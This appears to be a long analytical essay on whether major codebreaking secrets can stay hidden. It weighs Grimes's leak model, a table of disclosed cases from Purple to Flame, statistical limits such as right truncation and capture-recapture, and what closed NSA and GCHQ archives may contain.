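The choice of p is a much bigger problem than the algebra. All three scandals came out, and people who succeed in keeping a secret may differ from people who fail. Ross points out that those who succeed may threaten leakers with harsher punishment or choose more carefully whom to tell. He argues that taking the lowest of the three estimates solves this only if nobody has ever been more discreet than the people around PRISM. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also objects that secrets that never came out are missing, and adds that the head counts are guesswork. For example, the figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the entire staff of the NSA.

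Grimes had anticipated the first objection and conceded that exposed cases might make p too high. But he thought his generous head counts more than made up for this, because spreading one leak over more people lowers p. He also noted that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly, but Watergate is another exposed case, so it does not answer the objection. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, defended it in the discussion that nmrqip began, saying that three estimates were better than none. Grimes later reused the lowest of them in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

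The argument from head counts is right about the direction of the error, but it makes Ultra's secrecy hard to explain. If only 1,000 people at the NSA really knew about PRISM, p would be about 1 in 8,000 a year, and the chance of 10,000 people keeping a secret for 29 years would be roughly one in a billion. Yet the people who knew about Ultra did something very like that. Most likely, p differs enormously between groups. Wartime codebreakers who had sworn an oath and were proud of their work were much less likely to talk than employees who thought their agency was breaking the law. All three of Grimes's scandals involved conduct that an insider considered wrong, so they may be a poor guide to secrets that the people keeping them believe in.

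Ross also doubts that each year's silence is independent of the last. Someone who has kept quiet for ten years will probably keep quiet for an eleventh, and superiors can frighten subordinates into silence. If he is right, a secret that survives its first years becomes safer with age, and Grimes's formula overstates the chance that old secrets will leak.

A leak may also fail to expose a secret. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, notes that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, revealed in 2006 that the company was cooperating with the NSA, and that two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also tried to raise the alarm. Newspapers reported some of this, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. The Crypto AG allegations of the 1990s had a similar reception. Grimes's "time to exposure" is therefore closer to the time until somebody provides proof, which may be years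 after the first person talks.

Hagen also disputes the Tuskegee figure. Grimes counted from 1947 because he judged that the study became unethical once penicillin was available. But the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932, so the deception lasted 40 years. Using 40 years lowers p to about 2.6 in a million, and the chance of exposure for 10,000 people over 29 years from 69 to 53 per cent.

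Hagen goes further, saying that this one precedent rules out dismissing any theory about a secret of similar size and age. That seems too strong. Grimes's own formula gives a secret shared by 6,700 people about a one-in-three chance of lasting 40 years, so a single case that did so is unsurprising and doesn't show that such cases are common. The model still supports the view, which Hagen also accepts, that a secret shared by more people is more likely to come out, other things being equal. The 69 per cent figure illustrates this and shouldn't be taken as a measurement.

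### Why the acknowledged ideas are mostly rediscovered ones

The rediscovery cases are subject to the same kind of selection. An agency that admits to having a method unknown to outsiders reveals at least that the method exists. Once someone has published the method, the admission does the agency little harm and may bring it credit. GCHQ came forward when RSA was already an established commercial product, and its spokesman called the release part of a "pan-governmental drive for openness" under the new Labour government. Coppersmith, too, explained the S-boxes only after Biham and Shamir had made the attack public.

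Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* recounts that before the 1997 election GCHQ was also pressing the government to outlaw public-key encryption unless the authorities held everyone's private keys. Rediscovery removed GCHQ's main reason for silence, though it does not explain the exact date of the release, which came 21 years after Diffie and Hellman published. If nobody outside had found the idea, GCHQ would have had good grounds to keep Ellis's report closed, and we would not have this example to discuss.

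A hypothetical example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that agencies have had 100 important secret ideas, that outsiders have rediscovered 30 of them, and that the agencies eventually acknowledge half of the rediscovered ideas but only one in twenty of the rest. Historians would then know of 15 rediscovered ideas and three or four others. Because outsiders had rediscovered about 81 per cent of the known ideas, historians might conclude that ideas seldom stay secret, even though 70 of the 100 were still secret or had been until an agency released them. The lags in the table above are also right-truncated, meaning that the table leaves out lags that have not yet ended.

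DES is somewhat better evidence than public-key cryptography, because outsiders could see that there was a secret before any of them worked it out. IBM had published the S-boxes and declined to explain them, so a sceptic could have recorded the case in 1977 and waited to see whether anyone would find the explanation, which took thirteen years. To estimate how often outsiders catch up, we would need many cases listed in advance like this, including the ones nobody ever solved. Researchers have measured rediscovery rates for software flaws in roughly that way, but nobody has such a list for secret mathematics.

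## The case that the known examples cannot give a rate

Historians do have a list of secrets that came out, with dates. The table below gives seven. The year of disclosure is when the public learned that the secret work had happened. Where we know only the latest possible year for the advance, the lag in the table is a minimum.

| Advance | Year of advance | Year public | Lag in years | Route of disclosure |
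|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reading of Japan's Purple cipher | 1941 at the latest | 1945 | 4 or more | Official release, through a public inquiry |
| Ultra | 1940 | 1974 | 34 | Memoir |
| Venona | 1946 | 1995 | 49 | Official release |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | 1970 | 1997 | 27 | Official release, after rediscovery |
| CIA and BND ownership of Crypto AG | 1970 | 2020 | 50 | Leak |
| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM | 1974 at the latest | 1994 | 20 or more | Participant's article, after rediscovery |
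| Collision attack in the Flame malware | 2010 at the latest | 2012 | 2 or more | Technical forensics |

The lags average about 27 years. According to the third view, that average is a poor guide to how long secrets usually last and can't be used to estimate how many are still hidden.

### Purple and Flame

Purple was the American name for a machine cipher that Japan used for its diplomatic messages. According to the NSA (2008), US Army codebreakers had broken an earlier Japanese machine in 1935, Japan began using Purple in 1938, and senior officials in Washington were reading the decrypts in the months before Pearl Harbor. The break therefore came four to seven years before the public heard of it in 1945.

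The Americans nearly lost the secret several times. Time's December 1945 article *PEARL HARBOR* reports that a decoder tried to sell the secret in Boston. In Lisbon, American agents ransacked the Japanese embassy. Japan responded by giving its military attachés a new code, which the Americans still had not broken more than a year later. During the 1944 presidential campaign, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, heard that the Republican candidate, Thomas Dewey, knew the secret and might use it in a speech.

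Congress disclosed it. The committee investigating Pearl Harbor held open hearings from November 1945 into 1946, and newspapers had the story within weeks of the start. The Navy Secretary, James Forrestal, called the publicity a "terrible tragedy" but accepted it as a penalty of democratic government, according to *U.S. CODE BREAKING DISCLOSURES* (1945), in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. By the dates in the table, Ultra stayed secret about thirty years longer. Much of that difference comes from Congress wanting to know whom to blame for Pearl Harbor, which had nothing to do with how hard either secret was to keep.

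Even the thirty-year figure depends on when we say Ultra was disclosed. Marshall's letters to Dewey mentioned that the Americans, with British help, had decoded German as well as Japanese messages. He begged the committee to cut those passages, but it refused, as Time reported, so a careful newspaper reader could have learned in December 1945 that the Allies had broken a German code. Historians made so little of this that Winterbotham's book still surprised them in 1974.

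Earlier end dates are defensible for other cases too: 1986 for Venona, 1976 for public-key cryptography, 1990 for differential cryptanalysis and 1994 for Crypto AG. With those dates, and 1945 for Ultra, the average lag falls from 27 years to 14. The starting dates are also open to dispute. Ellis says in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that Williamson wrote up his simplest form of key exchange "much later than he thought of it". His report is dated August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman's main paper.

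Flame was a spying program that infected computers in the Middle East, most of them in Iran. Security researchers announced its discovery on 28 May 2012. It spread by posing as a Windows update, which a computer should accept only if it carries a valid digital signature from Microsoft. To sign a file, a computer reduces it to a short fingerprint with a hash function, in this case MD5, and signs the fingerprint. If two files have the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on one is also valid for the other. Flame's makers prepared two colliding certificates, one harmless and one that let its holder sign software as Microsoft. They got a Microsoft licensing service to sign the harmless one and copied the signature to the other.

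Marc Stevens, a cryptanalyst at the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped invent a method for making such pairs, and at first he assumed that Flame's makers had used it. When he examined the certificate with a detection tool he had written, he found an unpublished variant. Flame's makers had apparently used this variant in February 2010, and Stevens thought they might have been developing it before June 2009, when he and his colleagues released their own program.

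It is doubtful whether Flame's attack counts as a breakthrough. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, reconstructed much of the method from the one certificate that survived. Their closest-fitting reconstruction needed about 27 times as much computing as the estimate for the published attack, and they found no sign of superior techniques. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, quoted in Network Computing, expected agencies to be "very reluctant" to put a new technique into malware, where a target might find it. If he is right, forensics will mostly turn up methods that an agency is willing to lose. But Fillinger and Stevens saw no reason for Flame's makers to have held back anything better, since nobody had yet publicly described a tool that could detect such an attack.

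### Right truncation

A secret from 2010 can appear in the table only if it came out within 16 years, whereas one from 1940 has had 86 years. Such samples are right-truncated, and their lags are shorter on average than those of all the secrets that will eventually come out. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) reviews statistical methods for correcting this.

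Statisticians developed many of the methods in the 1980s to find out how long HIV takes to cause AIDS. Patients who had caught the virus from a blood transfusion were especially useful because doctors knew the date of infection. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* analyses an American data set of 295 such patients, all diagnosed between 1982 and 1986. Someone infected at the start of 1985 could be in the data set only if they fell ill within two years. Many others infected at the same time were still healthy, and nobody collecting AIDS cases would have known about them.

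Lagakos and colleagues dealt with the problem by working backwards from the longest delay, comparing each case only with others that had had enough time to show a delay of that length. We can apply this method to the seven secrets as of 2026. Six are old enough to have lasted 50 years, and only Crypto AG did, so a 50-year lag gets a weight of one sixth. Of the five others old enough to have lasted 49 years, only Venona did, so a 49-year lag gets a fifth of the remaining five sixths, which is also one sixth. Ultra, public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis get one sixth each in the same way. Flame enters the comparison only for lags of 16 years or less, where it shares the last sixth with Purple.

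The correction raises the average only from 27 to 30.5 years, because six of the seven cases are already old. The corrected average applies only to secrets that come out within 86 years, the longest period these cases cover. Seaman and colleagues explain that, without further assumptions, the data cannot show what proportion of all secrets that is. In principle, it could be anywhere from none to all.

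A little algebra shows why. Suppose that N secret advances all began T years ago, and that a share h of them will never come out. Among the rest, let F(t) be the chance that a secret is out within t years, and let f(t) be the corresponding probability density, which describes how likely each lag is. The expected number of cases visible today is

N(1 − h)F(T),

and for lags up to T years, the visible ones have the density

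(1 − h)f(t) ÷ [(1 − h)F(T)] = f(t) ÷ F(T).

Secrets that never come out make the list shorter but don't change the pattern of lags on it, so the factor 1 − h cancels and nobody can learn anything about h from the lags. The number of cases doesn't determine h either, because a few secrets that mostly come out can produce the same count as many that mostly stay hidden.

For example, suppose that secrets that can come out do so at a constant rate of 3 per cent a year, so that F(t) = 1 − exp(−0.03t). The true mean lag is then 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33 years. After 50 years, F(50) is 0.777, so about 22 per cent of these secrets are still hidden. Those have the longest lags, so the mean among the visible cases is only 19 years.

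| Share that never comes out (h) | Mean lag of visible cases | Secrets in all | Still hidden | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 years | 13 | 3 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 19 years | 26 | 16 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 19 years | 129 | 119 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 19 years | 1,287 | 1,277 | 99% |

In all four rows, the historian would see the same ten cases with the same spread of lags. With a hundred visible secrets, the historian could estimate the shape of f(t) ÷ F(T) more precisely, but the total could still be 129 or 1,287.

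One way to estimate the missing long delays is to assume a shape for the whole distribution of delays. For the transfusion patients, Kalbfleisch and Lawless assumed that infections had been growing exponentially and that the time to AIDS followed a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve often used for lifetimes. They fitted this curve to the short delays and used it to estimate the long ones. Seaman and colleagues warn that a good fit within the observed period is no evidence about what happens after it, and that the data may be missing a separate group with much longer delays. Codebreaking secrets could easily include such a group, for example methods that an agency means to keep secret for as long as anyone uses a certain kind of cipher.

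These methods also leave out h from the start. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, for instance, defines its population as the patients who will eventually have the reaction. That makes sense for a doctor who wants to know how soon a reaction appears. Applied to secrets, the same definition would exclude those that never come out, which are the cases people most want to know about.

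The worked example probably understates the effect of truncation, because all its secrets have had the full 50 years to come out. If they had begun at a steady pace over those 50 years, the visible mean would be 13 years, or 10 if the number beginning each year had grown by 5 per cent a year. Epidemiologists face the same problem, and *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* notes that the bias is greatest while an epidemic is growing. If agencies made more advances as they expanded after 1945, the lags of the known cases could be much shorter than the true ones.

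### Fame and official release

We cannot treat the average lag of the known cases as a minimum, because the bias can also run the other way. The seven cases in the table are not a random draw from the disclosed secrets, since long-kept ones such as Ultra and Crypto AG are more likely to become famous. A codebreaking success that a newspaper reveals after six months may get only a paragraph in a specialist history, if anyone remembers it as a secret at all.

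In the same example, suppose that a disclosed secret's chance of becoming a standard example is proportional to its lag, so that one kept for 40 years is four times as likely to be chosen as one kept for 10. The mean lag of the chosen cases is then 29 years, still below the true 33. If the chance rises with the square of the lag, the 40-year secret is sixteen times as likely to be chosen, and the mean is 34 years. The effects of truncation and fame could cancel out, or either could be stronger, and we can't tell which from the list.

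Official release is also selective, as GCHQ's handling of public-key cryptography showed. Ellis wrote that most scientists want to publish first, but that cryptography is most valuable when possible adversaries know least about it. Agencies therefore normally reveal a secret only when, in his words, "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". He followed the same rule in his own history, saying at the start that he would mention only techniques that were already public.

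His rule does not cover every release. Coppersmith (1994) wrote *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* partly to dispel the suspicion that DES contained a trap door. But the attack he discussed was already public, so both men wrote about secrets that were no longer worth keeping. A method that still works against an adversary's ciphers is much less likely to be among the known cases, however old it is, so those cases probably include too few of the most useful secrets. Whether that makes the known lags too short or too long depends on how long a codebreaking method stays useful, which agencies also conceal.

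### Estimating the total from overlaps

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They net some, mark them, put them back, and later net some more. If two fifths of the second catch carry marks, the first catch was probably about two fifths of all the fish. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, with overlapping lists of people instead of catches. One could try it on secrets by treating each route of disclosure as a list.

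Suppose that leaks have revealed 20 secrets and official releases 15, and that 6 secrets are on both lists. Of the 15 that officials released, 6, or 40 per cent, had also leaked. If leaks are equally likely to reach the secrets that officials release and the ones they don't, the 20 leaked secrets should be 40 per cent of the total, which is

20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50.

The two lists contain 29 different secrets, so 21 would still be hidden. This at first seems to be the number we could not get from the lags.

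The answer depends on the two routes being independent. *drpop* (2021), which presents software for such estimates, formally assumes that a case is equally likely to be on one list whether or not it is on the other. With only two lists, this assumption cannot be checked, because checking it would require knowing how many secrets are on neither.

The assumption is probably false for secrets, because a leak often leads to an official release. Once a secret is in the newspapers, an agency loses less by confirming it and may want to correct the story. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) studies the same problem in lists of drug users. A court may send a convicted user to a treatment clinic, which puts that person on both lists but doesn't help estimate how many users are on neither. Jones and colleagues compare this to setting aside some of the first catch of fish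 and counting them again in the second.

Suppose officials released four of the six shared secrets only because those secrets had leaked. Without those four, officials would have released 11 secrets, of which 2 had leaked, and the estimate would be 20 × 11 ÷ 2 = 110. If leaks had caused five of the six releases, the estimate would be 200. The simple calculation gives 50 in every case, so it is too low whenever leaks cause releases, and the error grows quickly as fewer of the overlaps are independent.

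The known cases suggest that most overlaps are of this kind. GCHQ, Coppersmith and the British officials who relaxed the ban on mentioning Ultra all acted after others had published the secret or seemed about to. There could also be an opposite effect, since an insider has little reason to leak something the agency has already released. That would make overlaps too rare and the estimate too high, but this effect seems weaker because agencies release little that anyone would want to leak.

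Neither correction accounts for secrets that cannot come out by either route. If another 500 secrets had no chance of being leaked or released, the two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 50. Capture-recapture estimates only the number of secrets that could have appeared on a list. The h in the earlier formula drops out here as well.

With more lists, a statistician can test for some kinds of dependence, but must always make some assumption about the missing cases. Jones and colleagues showed this with data on 192,551 drug users in England who had appeared in records of treatment, arrest or probation. Four models reproduced the overlaps perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Standard practice would have selected the model with the highest estimate, about three times the published one. Experts could reject it because surveys and counts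 of drug-related deaths pointed to a much smaller number. Historians have no such outside check on the number of secrets, and they have at most a few dozen cases to work with.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) conclude in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that researchers must choose between models using knowledge of how the lists came about, because models that fit the data equally well can give totals that differ by any amount. If nobody can justify an assumption that way, they say, one should give no estimate. They still use the method themselves to estimate civilian deaths in the Kosovo war. Researchers usually know something about how the organisations compiling such lists found their cases, whereas an agency's reasons for releasing one secret and keeping another are mostly secret.

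### What the known cases can still show

The lags do set an upper limit on the share of secrets that come out within a given time. The share disclosed within t years is (1 − h)F(t), which cannot exceed F(t) ÷ F(T), the share of visible cases with lags of t years or less. In the worked example, a third of the visible cases came out within ten years. The true share is 26 per cent if every secret comes out eventually and less than 3 per cent if nine in ten never do. So a historian with a fair sample of the disclosed cases could say that no more than a third of such secrets come out within ten years, but could not give a minimum. Even that upper limit may be too low, because long-kept secrets are famous and the sample may include too few early leaks.

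The known examples can also give a minimum for the hidden share at a past date. Five of the seven advances in the table had happened by the end of 1973 and, according to the table, only Purple was public by then, so the hidden share was 80 per cent. Any pre-1974 secret revealed in future will raise that figure. To make it a real minimum, we would need to add every other comparable success that the public knew about in 1973, which would lower it. Historians could in principle compile that list. For the present day, the same method gives a minimum of zero, because every case anyone can name is already public.

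People who think great secrets can last may reply that they never claimed to know a rate. One confirmed case is enough to refute the claim that such secrets cannot last, and three of the seven cases stayed hidden from the public for more than thirty years. That reply seems correct, but a single case also refutes the claim that an agency's best ideas are always safe, since outsiders matched GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography within six years. Neither argument requires knowing N or h.

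However, the reply does not justify moving from "this can happen" to "this has probably happened many times". The lags are equally likely whatever h is, so by Bayes's rule they cannot change the odds on it. A reader who thought that one secret in ten never comes out has no reason to change that estimate after learning how long Ultra and Crypto AG stayed secret, and neither does one who thought it was nine in ten. The number of known cases would help if we had independent evidence of how many secret advances there have been. In the worked example, a historian who learned from staff records or budgets that agencies had made about 130 advances could conclude from the ten visible cases that h was near 0.9.

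## What the closed Cold War archives may contain

The codebreaking agencies' own files are the obvious place to look for an independent count of secret advances. American agencies probably hold billions of intelligence records from the Cold War, according to *Understanding US Intelligence Records* (Keeley, 2024). The NSA and the codebreaking branches of the armed forces had 93,067 people at their peak in 1969, a figure the historian Matthew Aid took from the NSA's internal history when the National Security Archive published it in 2008. Nobody can turn either figure into a count of advances. The files include payrolls, supply records and routine reports, and outsiders have seen only a small part of them.

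### What is open

In 1996 the NSA released 1.3 million pages of signals intelligence from the Second World War. Budiansky used them to write a history of Allied codebreaking, and for a while the subject had new conferences, societies and journals. In 2010 he found only a few "highly selective releases" from the later decades, mainly on limited aspects of Venona, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis. These were largely booklets by government historians, released without most of the files behind them.

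Keeley reports that by 2024 the agencies had released some "single-source reports" from the 1950s and 1960s, which are reports based on one kind of source, such as an intercepted message. Most of those from the 1970s onwards remained classified. He quotes the historian Christopher Andrew, who said in 1995 that the NSA had not declassified a single decrypt, and thinks the problem has eased only a little since.

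Andrew's remark is no longer literally true. *Intelligence, U.S. Foreign Relations, and Historical Amnesia* (Walton, 2019) cites NSA records on the Vietnam peace talks of 1972 and 1973. They show that the agency gave Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, the intercepted communications of foreign powers. Kissinger never mentioned the NSA in the 1,500 pages of his White House memoirs.

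Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1995) gives the fullest inside account of the period, and Budiansky used the censored version for the Korean air war. Johnson wrote the four volumes for readers with high security clearances, and the National Security Archive had obtained the first three by 2008. Aid admired their candour, because Johnson described the NSA's failures as well as its successes. But almost all the documents Johnson cited remained classified. Budiansky points out that outsiders therefore cannot check how Johnson used his evidence, or whether it would support a different interpretation.

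In Britain, GCHQ released large quantities of wartime papers in the 1990s and a few from the early Cold War. In 2010 the British and American governments published the text of UKUSA, their post-war agreement to share signals intelligence. GCHQ's other early post-war work was still largely unknown in 2001, when Richard Aldrich spoke at a conference at the Public Record Office, then the national archive. Crossland (2001), in *The seal is broken on '00' files*, reports Aldrich's understanding that GCHQ kept an officer at the Foreign Office to send signals intelligence files back to its headquarters, to keep them out of files open to researchers.

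### The limits on GCHQ's historian

GCHQ later gave John Ferris, a specialist in signals intelligence, exceptional access to its archives to write its authorised history, *Behind the Enigma* (2020). In an interview published in the John O'Groat Journal as *GCHQ 'more open than any other British security or intelligence organisation'*, he said he could not see anything on diplomatic communications or intelligence after 1945, or on technical matters that might still be relevant. Other agencies in Britain, America and Canada could ask him to remove passages about themselves. He thought he had lost about 5 per cent of his text, though he said GCHQ had shown him more than it had promised.

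Lomas and Murphy, in *GCHQ*, had expected such restrictions when GCHQ announced the project in 2017. They explained that some methods change little, so an old one may still be in use. Admitting that Britain had read other countries' messages, including those of its friends, could also cause a diplomatic row.

Even with these limits, most of the book is about the period after 1945, as the NSA historian Jessica Garrett-Harsch noted in a review that the CIA published in 2021. Ferris could write at length about GCHQ's staff, its quarrels with Whitehall and its part in the Falklands War. But he could not examine whether GCHQ found a new way to break ciphers in 1965, for example, or whether it used one against a foreign ministry.

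Ferris's one general claim about hidden ideas was that GCHQ's mathematicians make discoveries "five or 10 years ahead" of civilians and cannot publish them. That is roughly consistent with public-key cryptography, where outsiders took two to six years to catch up. But like the lags in the earlier tables, his estimate leaves out any lead that has not yet ended.

### Release rules and managed history

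American law gives the NSA several grounds for keeping a record closed. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, requires agencies to declassify most records of historical value after 25 years. Agencies can exempt information whose release would impair American cryptologic systems or activities. The exemptions narrow after 50 years, but an agency can still ask an appeals panel to extend them.

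Some statutes also protect information regardless of its age. The officials who censored Johnson's history marked each deletion with the law they relied on. Public Law 86-36, the National Security Agency Act of 1959, allows the NSA to withhold almost anything about its organisation, activities or staff. Another statute makes it a crime to disclose classified information about codes, ciphers or communications intelligence, and a third protects intelligence sources and methods. All three apply whether or not the codebreakers succeeded, so a reader can't tell from the marking whether the deleted words described a success or a failure.

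Britain reduced the normal closure period for official records from fifty years to thirty in 1968, as Aldrich recounts in *Policing the Past*, and Parliament later cut it to twenty. Departments can keep sensitive records for longer with a minister's approval. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not apply to GCHQ, and it exempts information that GCHQ has supplied to other public bodies, so a historian cannot use the Act to get that information from the Foreign Office instead.

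Aldrich argues that governments also influence what historians write by choosing what to release. His best evidence is from 1969, when the Cabinet Secretary, Burke Trend, and the former intelligence chief Dick White were planning an official history of wartime intelligence. White distinguished a history of "what" intelligence had contributed from a history of "how" the services had obtained it, and officials did not want to publish the second kind. Trend recommended an "accurate but controlled account" to compete with outsiders' books. A breakthrough in cryptanalysis belongs to the "how", so readers of a history limited to the "what" might learn that a minister had seen a foreign telegram, but not whether a mathematician had solved the cipher or a burglar had photographed the codebook.

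Aldrich has less direct evidence for the 1990s. He suggests that generous releases "side-tracked" historians into subjects the agencies had chosen. He also reports a sceptical view that the files concentrated on wartime enemies, which made spying on neutrals, allies and the agencies' own citizens seem less important than it was. At the 2001 conference he complained that too many academics treated the new files as "a free lunch". He seems right about the effect, but the agencies may not have intended it. Wartime files were the oldest and safest to release, and Aldrich himself thinks historians should welcome them.

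Budiansky makes a related complaint that the NSA favors past triumphs, such as the Battle of Midway, when it chooses what to release. If he is right, the files that remain closed should contain a higher proportion of failures than the released ones.

### What a closed file may hold

Some closed files do concern failures. The NSA released the part of Johnson's account that covers early American success against North Korean ciphers. According to Aid, the same codebreakers never broke any significant Chinese military cipher during the Korean War, and the NSA refused to declassify that fact. The CIA has similarly published histories of the U-2 spy plane and the Berlin Tunnel, from which it tapped Soviet telephone lines, but not of its disastrous attempts to run agents inside the Soviet Union and China.

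Other files contain messages that nobody had read. By the early 1960s the NSA had warehouses full of intercepts on magnetic tape. Johnson wrote that the backlog was becoming hard to manage and "embarrassing politically".

A file may also record a real success that needed no new idea. In 1944 the US Army began reading the Japanese Army's codes after what Johnson calls "a lucky battlefield retrieval of cipher material". Material can also come from allies. Crossland reports that the historian Eunan O'Halpin told the 2001 conference that a deal with Finland in 1939 had brought Britain 800 messages in a single day. Historians who knew only that the British had suddenly started to receive so much material might credit a brilliant cryptanalyst.

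Sometimes the embarrassing part is whose messages were read. In mid-1946, half of the finished reports that the US Army's codebreakers sent to Washington came from French communications, although France was an ally. Lomas and Murphy use the official history of the Special Operations Executive in France to show how much politics can matter. The Secret Intelligence Service suggested 11 changes to the history for operational security. The Foreign Office wanted more than 50, mostly because the author had criticised Charles de Gaulle and Britain was considering a second application to join the European Economic Community.

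Officials also withhold things that are already public. They cut passages about the Berlin Tunnel from Johnson's history even though the CIA had declassified its own account. They deleted much of his discussion of how America would check Soviet compliance with an arms treaty. Aid suspected that these passages concerned listening posts in Iran, which President Carter had already discussed in his memoirs. After the National Security Archive appealed, the NSA restored some of the deleted text in two of the volumes, so not all of the deletions had been necessary.

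The closed files may contain breakthroughs, since an agency has good reason to hide a method that still works. But a closed file is weak evidence of a breakthrough, because the same rules also cover failures, thefts, borrowed material and old embarrassments.

### Soviet ciphers after 1948

The Soviet Union's ciphers for its most important messages are a good test because they were the Americans' main target and Aid has told their history in some detail. His account goes well beyond what the NSA allowed readers of Johnson to see.

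| Period | Aid's account | What survives in Johnson's text |
|---|---|---|
| October 1948 | Soviet cipher changes ended all British and American access to high-level messages | The heading "Black Friday" and a discussion of who might have been spying |
| 1948 to the late 1970s | The Americans needed almost thirty years to solve such ciphers again | The early Eisenhower years were "the blackest period" for intelligence on Soviet forces |
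| Late 1970s | The NSA regained "some degree of access" | Cryptology was producing "the best information" since the Second World War |

The evidence for the losses of 1948 is strong. The US Navy was already trying to explain the cipher changes that October. Johnson considers which spies might have been responsible in what remains of his "Black Friday" section. He names Kim Philby and two other British agents of the Soviets, who knew the outlines of the American attack but not its technical details, and then William Weisband. There would have been little reason to look for culprits if the Americans had not lost something important. But we can't tell from these pages whether they lost everything at once. Johnson says that the Army turned "gradually" to a new source as its problem became more difficult, which suggests that the losses took more than a day.

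The new source was radioprinter traffic, which Soviet operators typed on teleprinters and sent by radio. The Army and Navy codebreakers received a little over $200,000 to develop interception equipment, which they began building in a basement under the cafeteria at Arlington Hall. Their machines punched the signals onto paper tape and printed the Russian letters alongside. They soon had so much Russian text that they recruited linguists from the State Department and colleges. Some of the messages were not enciphered, and from these the Army learned that the Soviets were passing American wartime supplies to Mao Zedong's forces in China. The files from these years may therefore describe valuable intelligence that required no codebreaking.

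There is also good evidence that the early 1950s were a poor period for codebreaking, although much of it concerns intelligence in general. A senior CIA official called them "the dark ages for communications intelligence". According to a 1953 report, the NSA hedged its findings so heavily that customers could hardly use them. Johnson's remark about the blackest period also covers aerial photography and human agents, and the sentences after it are missing. Between 1956 and 1960 President Eisenhower's administration launched 24 U-2 missions over the Soviet Union, at considerable risk. It would have had less need to do so if codebreakers had been reading the Soviet leadership's messages, though it might still have wanted photographs of missile sites.

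The evidence is thinner for the 1960s. In 1962 the NSA found no sign of Soviet missiles in Cuba in the signals it intercepted before a U-2 photographed them. But the intercepted messages may not have mentioned the missiles, so this failure does not prove that Soviet ciphers were secure. The NSA also followed Soviet missile tests and submarines, and during the Cuban crisis it detected changes in the readiness of Soviet forces, but it may not have needed to read high-level messages to do so.

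Aid's claim about the late 1970s has the weakest support. He says that a sentence the NSA failed to delete from Johnson's third volume hints at the breakthrough, but that sentence mentions neither the Soviet Union nor ciphers. Aid also says that codebreaking against poorer countries had improved dramatically during the 1960s, so the sentence could refer to that, or to the rigged machines that Crypto AG was selling at the time. American agencies gave correct warnings before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but they could have done so without a codebreaking breakthrough, by watching troops and listening to routine radio traffic.

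Aid was about to publish a history of the NSA when he made the claim, so he may have had other sources. But his figure of "almost thirty years" doesn't independently confirm the breakthrough, because counting from 1948 leads to the same one in the late 1970s, and the figure is wrong if that date is wrong.

If Aid is right, the public learned of this success about thirty years later, from an outside historian. That would make it a strong example for the view that major secrets last. We still would not know how the NSA did it. The agency may have found a new mathematical attack, but a faster computer, a careless Soviet clerk or a stolen key could also explain the success.

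### Unavailable or ignored

Budiansky blames the gaps in Cold War history on the fact that "the documents are not available". Walton disagrees, and thinks historians of American foreign relations have a great deal of material but ignore it. On 21 January 2019 he searched the website of *Diplomatic History*, a leading journal in the field. The phrase "American foreign relations" gave 2,177 results and "National Security Agency" gave 35, but the two together gave none.

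Walton concedes that search terms are imperfect, and the zero is probably misleading. An article could be about the NSA and the Vietnam War without using the phrase "American foreign relations". The figure of 35 is more informative, but it measures what historians wrote about, not what they could have read. Budiansky had done a similar search of several databases in 2010 and found fewer than two dozen articles from the previous five years that even mentioned codebreaking or signals intelligence. The two men found similar neglect but explained it in opposite ways, so the counts can't settle the argument.

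Historians' response when documents did become available is better evidence. Budiansky estimates that about 90 per cent of the work in the boom after 1996 was about the Second World War, which suggests that historians choose subjects for which files are available. Against this, Walton can point to 12 million pages of CIA records online and to the opened archives of several former communist states, which most historians of American diplomacy have not used.

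Researchers can also find traces of codebreaking in other agencies' files. In 1983 Ronald Radosh and Joyce Milton published *The Rosenberg File*, which drew on FBI papers released under the Freedom of Information Act. Johnson reveals that some of these papers were based on Venona translations and that the NSA had not known of the release. Outsiders were therefore using information from Venona twelve years before the official announcement, apparently without knowing where it came from.

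Walton's argument works well for the effects of signals intelligence on policy. He showed from declassified records that the United States helped pay for British bases in Cyprus after independence because both countries used them to listen to the Soviet Union. His argument is much weaker for breakthroughs in cryptanalysis, where Budiansky has the better case. Most of the reports that went to policymakers disguised how the agency had obtained its information, as Keeley explains, so even millions of them may contain nothing about a new method.

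### A mostly British and American sample

American or British organisations were responsible for six of the seven advances in the earlier table, in one case together with West Germany. No government has acknowledged making Flame, the seventh. Soviet and Chinese codebreaking is far less well documented. The communist records that Walton recommends include East German, Bulgarian, Czech and Lithuanian files, and material that the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin smuggled to Britain. These are useful for the history of espionage, but the list does not include the Soviet codebreakers' central archive or any Chinese archive.

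Purple, Venona and Ultra became public with the help of legislators, an information law or a government that chose not to stop a memoir. A Soviet codebreaker who wanted to publish his memoirs had no such help. Soviet and Chinese codebreaking successes may therefore have stayed secret for much longer than British and American ones. If so, the delays in the known cases would be a poor guide to how long those successes stayed secret.

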